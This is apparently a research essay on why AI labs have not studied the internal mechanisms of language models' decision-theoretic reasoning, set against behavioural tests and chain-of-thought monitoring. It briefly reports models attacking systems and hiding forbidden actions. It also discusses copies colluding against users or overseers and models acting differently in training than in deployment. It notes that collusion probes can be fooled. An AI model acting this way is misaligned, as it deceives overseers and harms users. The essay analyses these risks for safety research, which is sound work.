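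Lindsey's first reason is that reading what models write may soon catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey also cites the decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra. Both findings make it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

The second reason is a growing need for investigations. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision. Lindsey regards these as natural questions for interpretability. Because they concern how a model reached a decision, the new priorities can include research on decision-making. But they favour decisions that have already caused trouble, and no reported incident depended on the difference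 between CDT and EDT.

Anthropic also wants to anticipate how its training will affect a model's behaviour, which is hard. In the Kimi experiment, for example, training on a single game changed the model's answers about predictors and stag hunts, and nobody knows what changed inside it. Studying that change would fit Anthropic's stated aims.

### The argument over basic science

Both laboratories still do some basic science. Anthropic's team continues to study how models think and generalise, and has started to describe their cognition at several levels of abstraction rather than only breaking networks into components.

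Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries. Its members agree that some of the field should do it but disagree about how much. They think curiosity-driven work is already more common than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. They advise a researcher choosing their next project to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then look for an objective task that the findings help with. Lindsey's team uses such tasks less. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey finds them helpful as a final check but not during the research.

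One commenter on that post doubts that anyone can choose important science by its expected benefits. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse had they considered only plans that might bring benefits within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right, since rare breakthroughs and small improvements can each justify some of the field's effort. Newton and Darwin are also selective examples, because people rarely remember the curious researchers who found nothing.

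*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that interpretability takes a lot of effort, yet under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with easier methods that only read a model's text. The projects that survive are the ones that score well on the chosen task, which may not be the ones that add most to understanding. Research on decision theory would suffer as a result. If an observer could predict a model's choices equally well from its written arguments, an account of its activations would offer no advantage on a prediction task, even if it were the first to identify the computation behind those choices.

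Under its pragmatic approach, Google DeepMind counts a test of understanding as a proxy task if it checks a prediction that could turn out false, including a prediction about the effect of changing a model's internals. Predicting the effect of swapping a model's representation of p, the probability that copies choose alike, would qualify. The team would still want to know how the result helps to make AGI safe.

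Others reject the choice between the two camps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic camp is right to start from actual behaviour and data, but that both camps miss something. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field's record by listing improvements that came from studying networks' internals. One example is the discovery of induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This discovery led to better versions of a rival architecture. Few people could have predicted that benefit, which supports the case for basic science. The example also shows that understanding a network can make AI more capable without making it safer.

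### Closed weights and the cost of open ones

The reasons the two laboratories give would apply equally to research on how models do arithmetic or write poems, yet Anthropic has published studies of both. The reason decision theory in particular is missing therefore has to be inferred.

Closed weights do not fully explain the lack of a mechanistic study of decision-theoretic reasoning in frontier models. AI companies can record their own models' activations and have not published such a study either. Outsiders can study open-weight models, the best of which trail the best closed ones by months.

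Whether researchers can afford to study a large model at full size depends on the method. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting 16 such processors at $3 an hour each would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day.

Storing activations adds little if the model answers immediately. At two bytes per number, the activations at one token take up 60 × 7,000 × 2 = 840,000 bytes. Saving them at the last token of 1,000 prompts takes less than a gigabyte. Saving them at every token of 1,000 chains of thought, each 5,000 tokens long, takes 4,200 gigabytes.

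Attribution graphs would cost far more. Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. In the imaginary model, each feature would need 7,000 numbers to read from its own layer and 7,000 for every layer it writes to. If the features are spread evenly, each writes to about 30 layers:

30 million × (1 + 30) × 7,000 ≈ 6.5 trillion parameters

The transcoder would be more than six times the size of the model it was meant to explain. A university group could probably afford to swap p between short prompts on a full-size open-weight model, but not to build attribution graphs for it. Cost is therefore a better explanation for the lack of detailed circuits than for the lack of a simple swap experiment.

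Training Kimi K2.6 to defect showed that a small project can work with a capable open-weight model. Training takes more computation per example than recording activations. However, some companies rent out training without giving customers access to activations, so a project that can train a model may still be unable to examine its internals.

Results from an open-weight model might also not hold for a closed one. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses recent claims by the interpretability company Goodfire that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. One piece of evidence is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether this holds for models with secret architectures,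 but expects at least some of it to carry over. The same uncertainty would apply to an evidential calculation found in Kimi. Astra reportedly reuses its layers, which could let it perform the calculation differently.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI, whose models are closed, has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Companies evidently still see value in studying neurons, even though two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from explaining whole networks.

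### Tools that work better on short decisions

Google DeepMind's complaint that most techniques work poorly on long chains of thought is a good explanation for part of the gap. A deliberation that alternates between causal and evidential arguments, as Kimi's did, would be especially hard to trace.

The explanation is weaker for short decisions, such as an immediate answer in the game between copies, because the researcher knows which quantities to look for. Nanda reports that simple probes and steering work well in this situation. Anthropic has traced a three-step sum through Claude Opus 4.5, and a comparison of two expected values is not much longer. Tracing that comparison might still fail for other reasons, such as numbers that the Jacobian lens cannot read, but no published attempt has shown this.

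### Questions without an agreed answer

Disagreement among philosophers about decision theory could put researchers off. Newcomb's problem makes a poor benchmark because it has no agreed answer to check a model's choice against, as there is when a model adds 36 and 59.

No researcher gives this reason in the work discussed here, and it would not apply to most of DTBench, whose capability questions have agreed answers. A researcher could study how a model works out that an EDT agent should buy the sleep mask, using only cases that the model gets right. The best models score nearly perfectly on these questions, which makes the questions less useful for ranking models but more useful for interpretability, because the models reliably have the skill that researchers would be trying to explain.

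Researchers do not need a correct philosophical answer to study attitude questions either. They can predict that changing p from 0.6 to 0.9 will make a model cooperate, and test that prediction even if philosophers never agree on what the model ought to do.

### Expertise and demand

Probably few people know both decision theory and interpretability well, though nobody appears to have counted them. One example is Johannes Treutlein, who has written about evidential decision theory with Oesterheld and co-authored Anthropic's study of hidden objectives, which the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists under pragmatic interpretability.

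Existing experiments are better evidence that expertise matters. Researchers who steer models towards one-boxing usually treat it as one item in a long list of behaviours. Braun's instructions for producing one-boxing, for example, did not describe a decision theory. Gilg and colleagues had suitable tools, and one of their tasks appears to be a version of Newcomb's problem, but they were studying preferences between tasks. A decision theorist on either team might have suggested adding the termite letter.

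Researchers also study monitoring because developers need it. In *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, Baker (2025) says OpenAI has found chain-of-thought monitoring highly effective at catching misbehaviour during the training and deployment of frontier models. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers make monitorability a key metric when they decide what to build and release. The forum is an industry body, so its advice reflects what companies expect to use. Developers have no comparable use for a finding that a model compares expected values.

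These are stated reasons for studying monitorability. It is an inference that they also draw effort away from decision theory, but one that fits Anthropic and Google DeepMind well. Both companies have the weights, tools and staff, so a shortage of these cannot fully explain why they have not published the missing study. Both teams now ask what a project will do for safety. A monitor can help with many kinds of misbehaviour, while an account of how a model treats its copies would help with fewer.

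University researchers are freer to study questions with no immediate use. Their neglect of decision theory is more likely due to the cost of running large models and the shortage of colleagues who know both fields.

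## Does safety require knowing the mechanism?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind now judge interpretability projects largely by how much they contribute to safety. By that standard, tracing how a model makes a decision-theoretic choice is worthwhile only if models' decision theories affect how safe they are, and if researchers can't learn enough by watching what the models do. The second condition is harder to meet.

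### When one model makes many decisions

Models already deal with copies of themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, mentions that Claude may direct a team of its own subagents, or negotiate on one person's behalf with another instance of Claude. Anthropic also warns that, because Claude operates at scale, the same error can recur across many conversations.

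Suppose the drivers in a city hear rumours of a petrol shortage, and each asks the same model whether to fill up today. Filling up is better for each driver whatever the others do, so an instance that followed causal decision theory (CDT) and cared only about its own user would recommend it. If every instance gives that advice, together they cause the shortage. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about what its copies will choose can take this into account. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen want models to consider whether it would be worse if all their instances made the same recommendation. In a proposal on the charitable funding site Manifund, they argue that AI systems that follow CDT would be worse at cooperating and easier to exploit.

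The same disposition could also do harm. Some oversight relies on one instance of a model to judge another, and an agent that coordinates with its copies may be a less independent judge. Anthropic's researchers had this concern when they created the one-boxing questions that steering studies now reuse. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties.

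It is unclear which decision theory is safer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* notes that a misaligned model might find some ways of seizing control harder if it followed causal decision theory (CDT). But CDT agents might be more prone to "turf wars" with each other, which could disrupt a company's internal security. Thomas Larsen, who helped to fund the Manifund project, was unsure whether progress on such questions would be helpful overall. This uncertainty is a good reason not to push models towards one theory yet, but a weaker reason not to study how they decide, because a developer would want to know that whichever theory turned out to be safer.

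Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, has described a more ambitious view associated with LessWrong. On this view, people must fully solve decision theory before building superhuman AI, because otherwise the AI might give in to certain threats or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Another participant in the discussion thought this was much less urgent than preventing an AI takeover, and suggested that an AI able to modify itself could solve the problem on its own.

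Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen are less optimistic about self-correction. They point out that a CDT agent that can shape its successors will want them to follow something like CDT too, however intelligent the agent is. The same is true of other theories, so an early accident of training could have lasting effects.

### Attitudes that nobody chose

Such an accident is possible in principle. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn a value for each act while a predictor responds to their policy, the probability of taking each act. If such an agent settles on a policy, every act it still takes must be at least as good as any other, given the predictor's response to that policy.

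One-boxing fails this test because, when the predictor expects it, box B is full and taking both boxes would earn $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Two-boxing passes because the predictor then leaves box B empty, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent can therefore settle only on two-boxing, even though it would earn more by settling on one-boxing. If the predictor foresaw each individual choice, including its random part, the agent would learn to take one box instead.

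Kimi K2.6's shift towards CDT after training on a single game suggests that this pressure can affect a language model's stated views as well as its moves. But one commenter on the Kimi report observed that companies have a commercial reason to resist it, because they want their agents to work well together. They can encourage mutual cooperation by rewarding a whole team for its joint result. Another commenter replied that companies have no incentive to go further and make models think sensibly about decision theory in general.

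One of DTBench's developers says the team built the benchmark partly to catch a shift towards CDT in time. The developer thinks the continuing trend away from CDT is evidence that companies are not yet training models very hard in ways that favour it. That inference is sound only if models act in line with their answers on the benchmark. Nearly perfect scores on the capability questions don't establish this, because a model could know EDT's answer and pick it on a test, but still undercut its copies when doing real tasks.

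The people most concerned about this gap propose to close it with more behavioural research. Another commenter on the Kimi experiment hoped that Redwood Research would build a benchmark of decision-theoretic behaviour. The Manifund proposal is to change models in one domain, such as their stated opinions, and measure the effect in another, such as their choices. Neither plan involves studying activations.

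### The case for behavioural evidence

Advocates of pragmatic interpretability think safety work can succeed with much less than a full account of the mechanism. Google DeepMind stresses that researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested with only a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside it. Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. If Nanda is right, there is no known way to achieve safety that depends on such understanding.

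Overseers can also read the model's written reasoning. That evidence is getting weaker, but copies that negotiated over many rounds would probably still have to write down part of their planning. A monitor that caught them harming a user would be useful whether they had reasoned evidentially or repeated a pattern from their training text. It would also catch much misconduct that doesn't involve copies. For a company choosing its next project, this is probably the most persuasive argument against doing the mechanistic study.

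A more basic objection is that a model may have no stable decision theory to find. One commenter on the Kimi report argues that a model contains many personas that would each favour a different theory. A model that praises FDT may be telling users what they want to hear, since people who bring up such a niche theory usually like it. Kimi's answers did vary before the training, when it sided with CDT in about 12% of nearly 1,000 answers to the same question. Bell and colleagues also found Newcomb-like problems in which a learning agent can never settle on any policy.

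If the objection is right, a developer would learn more from measuring how a model's choices vary between users and instructions than from looking for a single rule. But personas could make different choices and still share mechanisms. Gilg and colleagues found that prompted personas partly share one preference vector, and the personas might also share a way of comparing options.

Anthropic cares more about whether Claude acts ethically than about its ethical theorising, but it also wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot fully confirm this, because a model can do the right thing and give a false account of why.

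### Two models with the same answers

Suppose two models both cooperate with an exact copy, take one box in Newcomb's problem and pay when they receive the termite letter. Both explain that their choice is evidence about things they cannot affect. One model estimates how closely its choice is correlated with the copy's and weighs this against the payoffs. The other recognises the puzzle and recalls a well-known answer, along with the usual argument for it.

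A company then has each model schedule backups for an office that shares an internet line with the office next door, where another instance of the same model does the same job. Each agent can start its backup at once or wait until night. Waiting lowers its own office's payoff by 1 unit and raises the other office's by 2, as in the game between copies. The company tells the agents only that they run the same software and that their choices match 95% of the time, whichever option they take. The instructions do not mention games or copies.

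Waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90, and starting at once has an expected value of 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, so the model that calculates waits. The model that relies on recall doesn't recognise a known puzzle here and probably starts at once, which is better for its own office whatever the neighbour does.

The two models also part in the opposite direction when the wording is familiar but the correlation is weak:

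| Situation | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Model that calculates | Model that recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook game, choices match 95% of the time | 0.90 | 0.10 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Backups, choices match 95% of the time | 0.90 | 0.10 | Cooperates | Probably defects |
| Textbook game, choices match 60% of the time | 0.20 | 0.80 | Defects | Cooperates |
| Textbook game, each copy independently cooperates 90% of the time | 0.80 | 1.80 | Defects | Cooperates |

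In the last row, the model already knows how often it cooperates, so its present choice tells it nothing new about the copy.

A researcher could run all four tests without looking at a model's activations. Some real models have already diverged on such tests, as DeepSeek and Grok did when the prize in box B fell to $1,001. Kundu and colleagues found further signs that models do not simply calculate. Some cooperated much less when the prompt stated how different the players were instead of how similar, although the two figures carry the same information. The 50% threshold they derived for their prisoner's dilemma also holds in theory with more players, but the models had much more difficulty cooperating in that version.

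### What behavioural tests can miss

These tests work only if the model treats the prompt's claims as true. OpenAI considers such tests unreliable for measuring whether models pursue what they think a grader wants, because models can doubt claims in their prompts. It instead trains two copies of a model on articles and textbooks written as though opposite facts were true, and compares how the copies behave. A researcher could adapt this method by using one set of documents that says instances of the model nearly always make the same choice, and another that says they choose independently. The model that calculates should cooperate more after training on the first set than on the second, while the model that recalls should behave the same after both.

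Even a good test covers only situations like the ones in it. If a model passes 300 varied tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a million decisions a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. Copies of one model would also tend to fail in the same situations, so many failures could happen at once. Researchers could use a confirmed mechanism to identify which untested situations to worry about, such as those where the model misjudges how alike its copies are.

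The hardest case is a model that reasons differently once deployed. In a comment on Redwood Research's argument that reward-seeking models will follow CDT, one reader suggested that a model might follow FDT throughout and still look causal in training. It could conclude that its actions are evidence about its surroundings in deployment but not in training. No test that the model recognised as training would reveal the difference. Researchers might reveal it by suppressing the model's awareness of being in training, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. That would require access to the model's internals, but not a full account of how it decides.

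Critics of this middle course think it can give false confidence. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that a tool that puts activations into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) describes a related weakness in probes that seemed to detect secret cooperation between agents almost perfectly. A probe could score well by detecting the instruction to collude, whether or not the agent followed it. The paper therefore adds agents that received the same instruction and refused, and trains a new probe on agents that made different choices given identical prompts. A probe for evidential reasoning would need similar controls, since it might otherwise detect only that the prompt mentions a copy.
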